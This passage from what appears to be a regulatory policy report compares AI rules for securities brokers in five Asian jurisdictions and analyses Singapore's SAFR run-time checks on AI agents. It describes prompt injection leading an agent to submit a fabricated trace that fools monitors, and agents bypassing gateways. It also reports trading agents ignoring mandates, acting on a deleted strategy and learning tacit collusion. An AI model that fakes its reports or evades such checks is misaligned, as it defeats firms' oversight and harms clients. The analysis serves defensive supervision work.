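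That restriction probably burdens small providers most. An analyst with one secret strategy has to register with SEBI, obtain empanelment, write the research report and get the software onto a broker's servers. These steps cost about the same for a strategy with 50 subscribers as for one with 5,000. Renting space on a larger provider's platform would be cheaper, but NSE doesn't allow it. The costs may help explain why so few of the 12 offer black boxes, although some platforms mainly let customers build their own rules and have no need to hide any.

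The largest enforcement effort so far concerns the 2022 advertising rule. SEBI brought proceedings against 122 brokers for staying connected to platforms that promised returns, then offered them a settlement. According to SEBI's *Settlement Order in respect of Settlement Applications filed under the Settlement Scheme*, dated 17 March 2026, 111 of them paid Rs 100,000 (roughly US$1,100) each. Those that paid include well-known Indian brokers such as Zerodha, Angel One and ICICI Securities.

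The settlement payments were too small to hurt the brokers financially. TradeTron had collected Rs 12.1 million in connection fees from 86 brokers, an average of about Rs 140,000 each, so a typical broker paid less to settle the case than it had paid to join the platform. The flat sum let SEBI close 111 similar cases at once, but it did not reflect how many clients each broker had exposed.

ATS Share Brokers didn't settle in time and contested its case. It argued that API access is a standard service that SEBI permits, that it offered the service to any client who applied, and that providing a connection doesn't mean endorsing whatever runs through it. It also said it had no contract with TradeTron and no control over the site. SEBI's adjudicating officer rejected these arguments. Under the 2022 rule, a broker that helps a platform function by connecting its systems to the platform is associated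 with it, even without a contract or a share of the revenue.

ATS had a point about control, because a broker with a general-purpose API could not easily check the claims on every outside website. The 2025 circular deals with this better than the 2022 rule did. A broker now knows which providers it is connected to, must approve them itself, and runs their software on its own servers, so it would have a much harder time arguing that it didn't know what its clients were using.

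## Singapore: proposed run-time checks on AI agents

India's exchanges test a trading algorithm before clients use it, but an AI agent that passed such a test could still behave differently later. On 3 July 2026 MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). It proposes run-time controls, which automatically check each action just before the agent carries it out.

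SAFR is for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, submitting trading orders or settling insurance claims, according to Fintech News Singapore. It is not meant for tools that only make recommendations for a person to review.

### An industry proposal

MAS developed the 22-page paper with eight industry members, including HSBC, J.P. Morgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa, according to *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026). Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software that monitors traffic between computer systems, and argues that firms need such software before they can adopt SAFR. The article is still useful because it quotes the paper's definitions.

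SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and it does not anticipate what MAS may expect later (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A broker can therefore ignore it without breaching any rule, but must still control its agents under MAS's AI guidelines. SAFR is one method the broker could use.

Some software companies have blurred this point. Affinidi, which sells controls for AI agents, cites SAFR and wrongly calls run-time controls "the regulatory requirement".

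The paper identifies three gaps in how firms now govern AI. Firms test models before launch and audit them afterwards, but nobody checks an action as it happens. When a system refers a decision to a person, it typically sends "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline or audit record. Each firm has also built its own safeguards, which don't work with other firms' systems.

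In a passage quoted in Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*, the paper calls having people approve everything "operationally impossible" because agents make too many decisions too quickly. Julia Leung of Hong Kong's SFC reached a similar view about the intermediate steps an agent takes.

### Four components

Before acting, the agent submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. One field describes the action and another lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the four components that process the envelope:

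- Agent identity links the proposed action to a registered agent. This check comes before any other.
- The controls repository is the firm's rulebook. It combines the firm's own policies, regulatory requirements, product rules and the mandates that users have given.
- The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant controls and picks one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
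- The audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can later change without leaving a trace.

Boksic divides the controls into two kinds. Generic controls, such as authorisation checks and exposure limits, give a definite yes or no. AI-specific controls, such as checks on the quality of the agent's evidence, often give only a probability. For example, a computer can determine whether an order exceeds S$50,000, but it can only estimate whether three news articles justify selling a bank's shares.

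The outcome depends on five factors: how easily the firm can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. Two payments of S$5,000 can therefore have different outcomes, because a transfer between a client's own accounts is easy to reverse, while a payment to a stranger abroad may be impossible to recover. Under SAFR, each firm configures its own rulebook.

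### Rebalancing a portfolio

Suppose a client has told a broker's AI agent to keep 60% of an account in shares and 40% in bonds. After a good year for shares, the account holds S$500,000, of which S$335,000, or 67%, is in shares. The agent proposes to sell S$35,000 of a share fund and buy a bond fund with the money. The limits below are invented, but the steps follow SAFR.

1. The agent submits an envelope for the sale. It names the account, the fund, the amount and the lowest acceptable price, and shows that the agent looked up the holdings and calculated the 67%.
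2. The broker's system finds the agent in its registry. A different program using the agent's name should fail at this step.
3. The system retrieves the controls that apply: the client's mandate, a limit of S$50,000 on any one order, a list of approved funds, and a rule that prices must be less than 15 minutes old.
4. The disposition engine weighs the order. The broker can't undo the sale at the same price, but the amount is within the limit and rebalancing is normal for this account, so the order goes to market.
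5. The log stores the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome, the basis for it and the time each stage took.

The agent then does the same for the purchase. Other proposals would end differently.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | The S$35,000 sale |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A small order in a fund the agent has never traded |
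| Escalate | The action waits for a person | A sale of S$80,000, above the limit |
| Deny | The action doesn't happen | A purchase of a fund that isn't on the approved list |

In this example, checking orders one at a time could also leave the client with S$35,000 in cash that should be in bonds, because the engine might allow the sale and then deny the purchase. The broker could avoid this with a control that checks both orders before either goes to market.

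When an action is escalated, the envelope gives the reviewer the agent's reasons and evidence in one place, which is much better than an email alert. The broker must still decide how long an order can wait and what happens if nobody answers. Withholding a suspicious payment is a safe default, but a sale has no equally safe default because prices may fall while the order waits.

The thresholds determine how much work reviewers have. A broker that rebalances 20,000 accounts a month, with two orders each, would check about 2,000 actions every working day. If the engine escalated 2% of them and each took five minutes to review, reviewers would spend a little over three hours a day on them. At 10% they would need almost 17 hours, and the broker might hire more reviewers or let them approve orders unread.

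### Installing the checks

Fintech News Singapore describes two ways for a firm to add SAFR to its systems. With native integration, the agent itself produces the record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests that an existing agent sends to other systems.

A gateway would suit a broker that buys its agent from a supplier and can't alter it. The gateway receives the order the agent actually sent, but may not receive the reasons for it. Native integration provides the reasons, but the firm relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

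That account may be false. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could use an injection, such as instructions hidden in a document the agent reads, to make the agent submit a fabricated but consistent trace. In the rebalancing example, the trace might list a price check that never happened. A firm can catch this only by comparing the trace with an independent record, which Treblle's software produces. Boksic therefore has a commercial reason to stress this weakness, but the argument is sound.

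A gateway is also useless if the agent can bypass it. Of the connection points that Treblle tracks, 17% were live but had no legitimate traffic. This is one company's data, but it suggests that many firms have forgotten connection points, and an agent might find one that leads to the order system.

### What firms have tried

*MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) lists three areas where firms have applied SAFR. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments, which helps with compliance checks. In client engagement, they draft material for staff to use, within approved limits on content.

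The paper's examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Most of these are payment companies or banks. Bank of Singapore, a private bank, most resembles the intermediaries that other regulators have in mind.

MAS does not appear to have published measured results, such as how many actions the checks blocked, how many of those were harmless, or how much delay the checks added. Mastercard and Visa also helped write the framework they were testing. The case studies are therefore reasonable evidence that firms can fit SAFR to their systems, but not that it prevents losses. The reported wealth management work involves reading and drafting, so it provides no evidence about agents that trade for clients.

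### The MindForge toolkit and the general framework

SAFR builds on the AI Risk Management Toolkit that the MindForge consortium published in March 2026 with an operational handbook. The consortium included 24 firms and other partners. Twelve of the firms were banks, eight were insurers, and the capital market firms included BlackRock, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge*. The consortium's first phase covered banks and generative AI. The second added insurers, asset managers, traditional AI and AI agents.

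RegTech Analyst's *MAS releases AI risk management toolkit for finance* describes the toolkit as covering largely the same topics as MAS's AI guidelines, from oversight to staff skills. For a broker's agent, this means deciding who is responsible for it and testing it before launch, and SAFR adds the check on each order.

MAS planned further work on AI agents when it released the toolkit. FF News reported that MAS would set up a work group under BuildFin.ai, its programme for AI in finance, to develop ways of managing risks from newer technologies such as agentic AI. SAFR came out of the same programme four months later.

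Related material on guardrails for banks, which Rajah & Tann Asia summarises, includes a case study on extracting and summarising documents. Such a tool might misread a client's income, and a guardrail could compare the extracted figure with the original. The same mistake is more dangerous with an agent, which could act on the wrong figure before anyone reads the summary. SAFR's test of evidence quality could act as a second check.

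Singapore also has a general framework for AI agents, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued in January 2026 for organisations in every sector. Organisations should monitor agents in real time after deployment and plan for unexpected risks, according to Mondaq. They should also tell users what an agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. None of SAFR's four components covers whom to contact, so a broker that adopted SAFR would still have to give clients a contact for problems such as an agent selling the wrong fund.

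### What the checks can miss

Each action in a series can be acceptable while the series as a whole is harmful. Suppose an agent manages an account of S$100,000 with a limit of S$5,000 per order. It places two orders of S$4,000 every trading day, each within the limit. Over 250 trading days the agent would trade S$2 million, and at a commission of 0.1% the client would pay S$2,000, or 2% of the account, perhaps for no benefit.

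None of SAFR's components specifically addresses this problem, although two features could help. An exposure limit would stop the agent from gradually building too large a position in one share. The check for unusual behaviour might detect a sudden rise in trading, but if the agent had traded this way since its first day, the pattern would look normal. Akka describes the engine as repeating its check at every step, but this doesn't measure the combined effect of the steps.

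A firm could write a cumulative rule into the repository, such as one that escalates any order that would take the month's trading above 10% of the account. That rule would have caught the agent on its second day. This would work only if the engine could look up past actions and someone had thought of the harmful pattern in advance.

Patterns across firms are even harder to detect. If 30 brokers' agents react to the same news by selling the same shares, each broker may see only orders within its limits, and only an exchange or a regulator could see the whole pattern. Limiting each agent's authority reduces how much it can sell but doesn't stop many agents from selling at the same moment, although Akka claims that such limits contain this risk.

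The checks also compare the agent's actions with its mandate, and the mandate may be wrong. If the client in the example is about to retire and needs the money within a year, 60% in shares is probably too much, but every order that restores the 60% will pass. IMDA similarly told the FSB that an agent can follow its steps and stay within its authority but still produce unfair outcomes. A broker would need to compare results across groups of clients to find such outcomes.

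Finally, a check on proposed actions never runs if the agent proposes nothing. An agent that is supposed to raise cash by March for a client's tuition bill might not sell anything. The audit log would contain no error, and the client would find out when the bill arrived. The broker needs a separate alarm for tasks the agent hasn't done.

### Clients' own agents and the next phase

A broker can apply SAFR's checks to its own agent, but a client's agent may log in with the client's password and look like the client. *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers on 19 November 2026 not to give agents their login details. Chia said a financial institution can't tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authority or is following instructions, and asked who is responsible if something goes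 wrong.

So far, MAS has proposed a common "know your agent" protocol, which it will develop in SAFR's next phase. A firm could use the protocol to learn who the agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, and how reliable it is. The firm could then set terms for the agent and give it a dedicated secure channel. A broker could learn, for example, that an agent may trade up to S$10,000 a day, but the protocol would not settle who pays if the agent buys the wrong shares within that limit. It would also work only if clients stopped sharing passwords, which they may not do if the secure channel is slower to set up.

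The government has made safe agentic transactions one of three national AI missions for finance, alongside fighting financial crime and improving loans to small businesses. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong, who also chairs MAS, announced the missions on 18 November. According to Chiang (2026), in *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime*, Gan said agents must work within defined limits and that institutions and companies remain accountable for actions taken on their behalf. The government plans trials in controlled settings, including some that build conditions into the transactions.

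The Future of Finance Institute, which MAS announced in June 2026 and which is now operating, is responsible for much of the practical work. It will update the AI toolkit with guides to deploying agents, and support SAFR through pilots and sandbox trials. Its board will include representatives of MAS, large financial institutions, technology firms and universities, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026).

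The sandbox that MAS is setting up with the institute so far covers corporate cash management and payments. In cash management, an agent could monitor a company's balances and bills and move tokenised deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens) within the company's mandate. Banks would decide which instructions to accept. These trials will test identity and spending limits well, but they won't show how to judge whether an agent's share trades suit a client. Hong Kong's sandbox for agents may have the same gap.

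MAS could use its 2027 consultation on agents to propose turning parts of SAFR into supervisory expectations, although the paper does not commit MAS to anything. MAS's AI guidelines took almost two years to go from consultation to their first start date. At that pace, new guidance on agents would not apply before late 2028.

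## One AI advice tool under the five regimes

An invented product makes it easier to see where the five regimes differ. A stockbroker with a licence to deal in shares and advise on them rents a language model from a developer abroad. It connects the model to its research and client records, so that the model can match shares to clients, and considers selling three versions:

- The drafting tool (version A) writes a recommendation, and an adviser approves it before the client gets it.
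- The direct tool (version B) sends recommendations to clients without anyone checking them first.
- The trading agent (version C) buys and sells for clients within the limits of a mandate they have signed.

The broker plans to launch on Monday 3 May 2027 in all five places, under the rules as they stood in December 2026. The answers could change when MAS's AI guidelines start to apply in October 2027 or when SEBI issues its own, which it has yet to do.

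### Before launch

Clients notice the drafting tool least, because they still hear from an adviser. Malaysia requires the most steps. The broker must test the software, fix any problem that could harm clients, and sign a contract that gives the SC access to the developer's relevant documents. It is unclear whether the broker must also notify the SC, since a quicker way to draft advice may not be a "major" new service.

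Hong Kong asks for more testing, but only as guidance. The adviser's approval provides the human check that the SFC expects, and the broker should also test the tool's accuracy and its answers to reworded questions. Because the broker connects the model to its own research, it counts as a developer under the 2024 circular and can't use the lighter treatment for off-the-shelf products. The broker has a binding duty to notify the SFC if the tool significantly changes its services. Linklaters says firms with high-risk uses must comply with the notification rules, while A&O Shearman only advises them to consider whether they have to notify.

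In Singapore, Japan and India, the broker can launch the drafting tool without any AI-specific steps. MAS will expect an inventory entry and a risk rating five months later. Japan's discussion paper creates no duties, and the FSA describes it as a basis for continuing dialogue. India makes the broker solely responsible for the output from the first day but prescribes no tests.

The direct tool is much harder to launch in Hong Kong than under the other four regimes. It conflicts with the SFC's expectation that a person checks advice before the client receives it, so the broker would have to persuade the SFC that another safeguard is as effective. The broker might, for example, limit the tool to recommending 30 shares that its analysts have already reviewed. The SFC's expectation is only guidance, yet it is a greater obstacle than India's binding AI rules, which would let the broker launch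 the tool without telling anyone first.

In Malaysia, the broker must notify the SC before launching the direct tool, which is almost certainly a major new service. In Japan, the suitability rule applies if the tool approaches clients with ideas, but may not apply if it only answers their questions.

Clients would also be told different things about the AI. In Hong Kong the tool should show a warning at every interaction. MAS's 2018 principles favour telling clients about AI, while Malaysia and Japan have no specific duty to do so. India's binding disclosure rule applies to investment advisers and research analysts, and it is unclear whether it also covers a broker that gives advice only as part of its broking.

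For the trading agent, licensing law matters more than AI guidance. Managing clients' portfolios is a separate regulated activity in all five places, so the broker must check whether its licence covers it. In Hong Kong, the broker doesn't need a separate licence if the portfolio management is wholly incidental to its share dealing. In Japan, it normally needs a separate registration.

India has the most obstacles. Portfolio managers must register with SEBI under its 2020 regulations and normally can't accept less than Rs 5 million (roughly US$55,000) from a client, which excludes most retail investors. A 2018 SEBI circular also requires brokers to keep evidence that the client placed each order, which an agent acting on a general mandate can't provide. The broker could instead offer the agent as a trading algorithm that clients switch on. An exchange would then have to approve it before launch,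 almost certainly as a black box, and the model would probably have to run on the broker's servers. It is unclear whether the foreign developer would count as the algorithm's provider or as a supplier to the broker.

One former regulator wants tighter limits on agents like this. Tan (2026), in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, reported that Menon, who now chairs the Global Finance & Technology Network, asked why an agent should have "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager". The broker could start by giving the agent the same limits on order size and single holdings as its human managers. But those limits apply to one account at a time, and an agent could repeat a mistake in 10,000 accounts, far more than a person could. The broker would therefore also need a limit on the agent's combined activity across all accounts.

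### When the provider replaces the model

Suppose the direct tool sends 5,000 recommendations a week. The broker tests it with 400 invented client profiles, and the model makes an unsuitable recommendation for two of them, or 0.5%. In September the developer replaces the model, and the new one makes an unsuitable recommendation for 40, or 10%. If the real clients resemble the test profiles, unsuitable recommendations rise from about 25 a week to about 500. The broker can catch this in time only if the developer warns it of the change or lets it stay on the old version.

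Malaysia's binding rules on system changes require the broker to analyse the risks before a change is made, which it can't do if the developer doesn't tell it about the change. The broker must also notify the SC if the change is a major enhancement of a critical system, which seems likely for the trading agent but is unclear for the other two versions.

In Hong Kong the broker should validate the model again after any material change. It probably doesn't need to notify the SFC, because the type of service to clients stays the same. In its draft, MAS also expected firms to validate AI again after significant changes and to be able to deactivate it, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed Rules Show MAS Is Ready to End Unchecked AI Growth*. Singapore's final controls on changes apply only from October 2028. Until then the broker can use the industry handbook that Linklaters summarises,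 which covers monitoring, contingency plans and managing changes. Japan has no rule on model changes, only the general duty to manage systems properly.

In India, the broker has nothing to file for the drafting and direct tools until its next periodic return. But if the trading agent is a black box algorithm, the broker should stop using it until the exchange has registered it again.

The developer can change its terms of use as well as its model. In *Use of generative AI language models by financial institutions* (2025), the compliance consultancy IQ-EQ advises firms to keep reviewing these terms, because some allow the provider to train its model on what users type in, and confidential information could end up in the training data. If the tool is connected to client records, a new clause allowing such training could do more harm than a slight decline in the model's quality.

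### A harmful recommendation to 500 clients

The broker doesn't catch the fault. In one week, the tool recommends shares in a small loss-making company to 500 clients who had asked for low-risk investments. The share price then halves.

The rules on suitable advice apply in all five places, and no regime excuses the broker because a model produced the advice. In Malaysia and Singapore, the broker needs a reasonable basis for a recommendation. The broker has the most room for argument in Japan, where it could say that the direct tool was only answering questions, unless the tool had suggested the shares unprompted.

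It is less certain whether the broker must report the failure. The duty is clearest in Hong Kong, where the Code of Conduct requires firms to report any material breach to the SFC immediately, and unsuitable advice to 500 people would surely qualify. Malaysia's same-day reporting rule may not cover bad advice from a working system, and Singapore's one-hour rule and India's rule on technical glitches probably don't.

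In Japan, securities firms must notify the authorities when they learn that their staff have broken the law. This duty could apply to the drafting tool, because advisers approved all 500 recommendations. With the direct tool, no member of staff made a recommendation, so on a literal reading the broker might have nothing to report, even though the clients suffered the same harm.

The clients' routes to compensation differ too:

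- In Hong Kong, the Code has firms write the suitability duty into their client agreements, so a client can sue for breach of contract.
- Singapore's Financial Advisers Act lets clients claim damages if they relied on a recommendation that had no reasonable basis.
- Malaysian clients can take a dispute to the Financial Markets Ombudsman Service.
- Indian clients can use SEBI's online complaints system and then dispute resolution.
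- Japan's Financial Instruments and Exchange Act normally bars securities firms from making good clients' trading losses. It has exceptions for faults such as misleading solicitation, clerical errors and computer failures, usually after the authorities have confirmed the facts.

A Japanese broker that wanted to repay the 500 clients would therefore have to show that a language model's bad recommendations fall under one of those exceptions. Misleading solicitation may be the closest, but it is doubtful that even this exception would apply if the tool described the company accurately but recommended it to the wrong people.

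The trading agent would have bought the shares itself. The clients would then complain that the trades fell outside their mandates, or that the mandates were unsuitable from the start. Orders for 500 accounts could also push up the price of a small company's shares while the agent was still buying, so the last clients would pay the most. An Indian exchange could block the agent by its identifier. The AI texts in the other four regimes don't call for such an identifier, so the broker would have to stop the agent.

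### The regimes side by side

In the table, "binding" means the broker breaches a rule if it doesn't comply. "Guidance" means the regulator expects the step and can hold its absence against the broker. "Unclear" means the text supports more than one reading.

| | Malaysia | Singapore | Hong Kong | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Technology rules binding; AI principles guidance | Guidance, from October 2027 | Circular is guidance; notice rules binding | Discussion paper creates no duties; existing Act binding | Liability, reporting and algorithm rules binding; AI guidelines pending |
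| Scope | All three versions, as software | All three, as AI | All three, as language models; whether trading is high-risk is unclear | All three, under general law | Liability covers all three; reporting of the drafting tool unclear |
| Notice to the regulator | Binding, before launch, for direct and trading; drafting unclear | None specific to AI | Binding, within seven business days after a significant change; drafting unclear | None specific to AI | Binding periodic return, after launch |
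| Registration | None for the tool; trading may need a wider licence | None for the tool; trading may need a wider licence | None for the tool; trading may need a wider licence | Trading normally needs a separate registration | Exchange approval binding for trading as an algorithm; portfolio registration may apply |
| Client disclosure | None specific to AI | Guidance: general disclosure | Guidance: warning at every interaction with the direct tool | Examples only | Binding for advisers and research analysts; unclear for brokers |
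| Human review | No specific duty | Guidance, matched to the firm's rating, from October 2028 | Guidance: a person checks advice first; unclear for each trade | Examples only | None yet for advice; evidence of each client order binding |
| Provider access | Binding contract terms for the SC and the broker | Guidance: broker accountable for the provider's AI | Guidance: assess the provider as far as practicable | Binding supervision of contractors that handle personal data | Broker solely responsible; detailed contract terms only proposed |
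| Incident report | Binding, same day; unclear for bad advice | Binding, one hour, for critical systems; bad advice probably outside | Guidance: immediate report of a material breach | Binding for staff misconduct; unclear for a model's advice | Binding for glitches and cyber incidents; bad advice probably outside |
| Inspection | Targeted technology assessments; no published AI findings | 2024 AI review published, banks only | No published AI findings; survey of 20 institutions | Risk-based inspections; no published AI findings | Yearly or half-yearly system audits through exchanges; no published AI findings |

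### Who learns of the tool first

If the broker launches the direct tool on 3 May 2027, Malaysia's SC will know before any client uses it. The SFC should know by 12 May, or months earlier if the broker accepts the SFC's invitation to discuss the tool at the design stage. SEBI might not know until April 2028 if the broker has no algorithmic trading software. MAS and the FSA might learn of it from an inspection, a survey or a complaint, none of which has a fixed date.

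In India, an exchange learns about the trading agent first and can refuse it, which no other regime allows for a single tool. Possibly no regulator learns about the drafting tool, because the broker could reasonably decide that it isn't a major service in Malaysia, a significant change in Hong Kong or a product offered to the public as AI in India.

India's recurring returns have one advantage over one-off notices. A Malaysian notice describes the tool on the day of launch, while an Indian broker has to describe its AI at least once a year. Chartered Secretary (2026), the journal of India's institute of company secretaries, calls the reporting duty "the backbone of SEBI's visibility into the AI landscape". That description is fair, but a broker could launch a tool, harm 500 clients and withdraw it before the return was due.

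### Who decides that the tool is high-risk

Singapore leaves the risk rating to the firm. Under the simple scoring used earlier for a client-reply tool, the direct tool would be high-risk and the drafting tool medium-risk, because an adviser checks the drafts. In Hong Kong both are high-risk, because a bad output could misinform clients or recommend an unsuitable product (Clifford Chance, *SFC circular to licensed corporations on use of generative AI*, 2024). That risk comes from the subject of the output, so the adviser's check is one of the safeguards against it and doesn't lower the rating.

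In Malaysia, the firm decides whether a system is critical, while Japan uses no rating. India's draft would sort AI by whether it may directly affect clients, so the regulator would set the categories, but firms could still dispute what "directly" means. The drafting tool would be a hard case because its text reaches clients only through an adviser.

Few published comparisons of these regimes exist, and most cover only two or three of them. IQ-EQ describes Hong Kong's circular and MAS's review of banks but does not apply them to a product. ASIFMA (2026) urged MAS to judge each use of AI by its overall risk instead of using fixed categories, and cited Hong Kong as an example. Hong Kong is only a partial example, because the SFC lets firms match their effort to the risk but itself classifies investment advice as high-risk. ASIFMA also asked MAS whether AI in regulated activities would automatically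 count as high-risk. If so, Singapore's treatment of advice tools would move much closer to Hong Kong's.

The firm's own rating can be more accurate, since the broker knows how its tool works and how many clients use it. But the broker also has a reason to rate the tool low, because a lower rating means cheaper controls. A medium rating for the drafting tool depends entirely on advisers reading the drafts, and they evidently weren't reading them carefully in the week of the 500 bad recommendations. Hong Kong's fixed category avoids that problem but creates some unnecessary work. A tool that drafts a two-line note on a company's results, for an analyst to rewrite, is subject to the same four extra measures as one that tells a pensioner what to buy.

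### Where inspection evidence is public

MAS appears to be the only one of the five regulators to have published findings from a supervisory review of firms' AI controls. The 2024 review covered banks, but in April 2025, when MAS had no AI risk guidelines, IQ-EQ used it to explain good practice to asset managers.

The SC has published the general technology weaknesses it found, and the FSA and SFC have published surveys in which firms describe themselves. India publishes orders against named brokers, with the facts of each case and the broker's defence. A compliance officer can learn more about the limits of a rule from one of these orders than from a page of good practices, but the published orders on trading platforms deal with advertising and connections, not the quality of a model's advice.

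There is no public evidence on how often advisers catch a bad draft, which is the most useful thing to know about the drafting tool. Each regulator could find out by asking ten brokers for a month of drafts, the approved versions and the time each approval took.

### Principles or prescriptive rules

Regulators and firms disagree about whether AI needs detailed rules or broad principles. The best argument for principles is that the technology changes faster than regulators can rewrite their texts. ASIFMA told MAS that "Prescriptive rules may quickly become obsolete", and these regimes partly support that view. India's requirement that algorithms run on brokers' servers suits small programs much better than language models. The SFC's human check suits the drafting tool but works badly for the trading agent. Malaysia's fairness principle, which the SC drafted before ChatGPT existed, applies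 unchanged to the direct tool.

Detailed rules can also encourage firms to do the minimum. An adviser who clicks "approve" 500 times has formally carried out the human check. Under a principle that the firm must prevent harm to clients, an inspector would ask whether the adviser had actually reviewed the advice. Japan's FSA is also concerned about lost benefits. Summarising its first discussion paper, the FSA (2025) encouraged institutions to take on challenges "without being overly cautious".

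The best argument for prescriptive rules is that a regulator relying on principles may not learn that a tool exists. MAS and the FSA have thoughtful texts on AI but no routine way of finding out that the direct tool has launched. Specific rules are also easier to enforce. If the broker never tested reworded questions, the SFC can point to a missing step, whereas a Malaysian broker that did a poor bias review can say it used its judgement, as the SC invited it to. A small broker may prefer clear rules too, because it can't afford lawyers to tell it how much compliance work is enough.

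ASIFMA's own letter shows that firms want precision once they have to apply a principle. ASIFMA asked MAS for criteria for "material AI risk" and for examples of what belongs in an inventory. It reported mixed support among its members for a template or decision tree from MAS, which some feared would become a prescriptive tool.

Prescriptive rules do not always go out of date. India's reporting duty is prescriptive, with a fixed form, a deadline and penalties, but it has stayed current through the arrival of language models and agents because SEBI defined AI broadly and asked for basic facts. Rules seem to last when they require a firm to state which tools it runs, who supplies them or which tool sent an order. They seem to go out of date faster when they fix the method of control, such as requiring a person to read every output or software to run on a particular server. This evidence comes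 from a handful of rules in five places, but it supports prescribing what firms report and leaving them more freedom in how they test.

None of the five regimes quite does this. Malaysia comes closest, with a binding notice and AI principles issued as guidance, but its notification form has no specific questions about the AI. India asks better questions, but often many months after launch. No one can yet show that either approach protects clients better, because no regulator has published how many clients received bad advice from AI.

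SEBI's coming guidelines will add some specific requirements to a regime that so far mostly determines who is responsible when something goes wrong. For the direct tool, the planned kill switch would help only if the broker noticed the 500 recommendations in time to use it. If a rule had required the broker to retest the tool whenever the developer replaced the model, the retest would have caught the fault earlier.

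## Which supervisory tools could scale to AI agents

The broker in the last section ran one trading agent. If agents become common, a regulator may have to supervise hundreds of firms that each run dozens of them, but the five regimes' tools mostly suit a small number of systems that seldom change.

Few securities firms let agents trade yet. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent could go rogue and because relationships between people still matter. According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run on their own for hours, but thought longer-running ones were not yet secure enough. Most of the evidence on trading agents therefore comes from cryptocurrency platforms and simulations.

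### Speed and actions without approval

The most detailed record comes from DXRG, a research group that builds trading platforms for agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two of its platforms. On one, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days starting in February 2026. Each account had an agent that decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait, and all the agents ran on the same language model. Together they made about 300,000 transactions.

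That is roughly 14,000 a day. If a person took one minute to approve each transaction, the work would require about 30 people on eight-hour shifts. The agents also bunched together. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. Purchases peaked at 441 in one minute, too fast for any team of reviewers to step in. Some crowding was inevitable because the agents had only 12 tokens to choose from, far fewer than the choices in a stock market.

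Written instructions did little to restrain agents on DXRG's second platform, where most accounts traded derivatives with pretend money at live prices. The typical agent took a position worth five times its stake in both calm and volatile markets. The developers tried making agents state how far the price could move before the platform force-closed the position. Agents that did so chose the same position sizes as before, and the platform force-closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for agents that didn't.

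*LiveMACE* (2026) tested five models in about 30 days of simulated trading in April and May 2026, and scored them from 0 to 1 on several skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the highest scores for using tools (0.894 and 0.864) and the lowest for following rules (0.634 and 0.612). Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but a firm shouldn't assume an agent that handles its trading software well will also stay within its mandate.

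### Model updates

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, treats providers' unannounced model updates as a basic problem for auditors.

They also cite an experiment that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times, across three financial tasks. Frontier models gave the same result between 50% and 96% of the time. Some small models almost always gave the same result, but were right only 20% to 42% of the time. So if an inspector reruns an agent on a disputed trade and gets a different answer, the cause could be chance, a new model version or a changed input. The inspector can't tell which unless the firm recorded the version and the inputs.

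An agent's memory can matter as much as its model. Barton and colleagues found that one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. A regulator that tracked only model versions would miss this fault.

### Agents that respond to each other

Trading programs can learn to cooperate without being told to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which two speculators knew what an asset was worth, other investors traded without that knowledge, and a market maker set the price. Heavy trading on private information moves the price and reveals the information. The two speculators would earn the most combined if both traded lightly, but each could earn more for itself by trading heavily while the other held back.

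Each speculator was a simple reinforcement-learning program that tried different actions and gradually favoured the most profitable. The programs couldn't communicate. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. The programs ended up trading less aggressively and earning more than they would have in competition, while prices became less informative and the market less liquid.

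The programs reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset, each program learned to trade gently and to switch to heavy trading if the price moved unusually far. The switch cut everyone's profits, so it was no longer worthwhile for one program to trade heavily while the others traded gently. In noisier markets, the programs reached the same result through a learning error that the researchers call "artificial stupidity". If a heavy order happened to coincide with a bad price swing, it received a very low score and the program stopped trying it. If the price swing was favorable, the program tried the order again and its score fell to a realistic level. Only the bad swings had a lasting effect, so the programs stopped trading heavily.

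These programs are much simpler than language-model agents. Both used the same algorithm and settings, and they needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, long after a real market would have changed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means making a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves deny that there was one. Brown is right about the ordinary meaning. This matters to a regulator because an investigator who searched for messages between the two traders would find none, even though other investors would still get worse prices.

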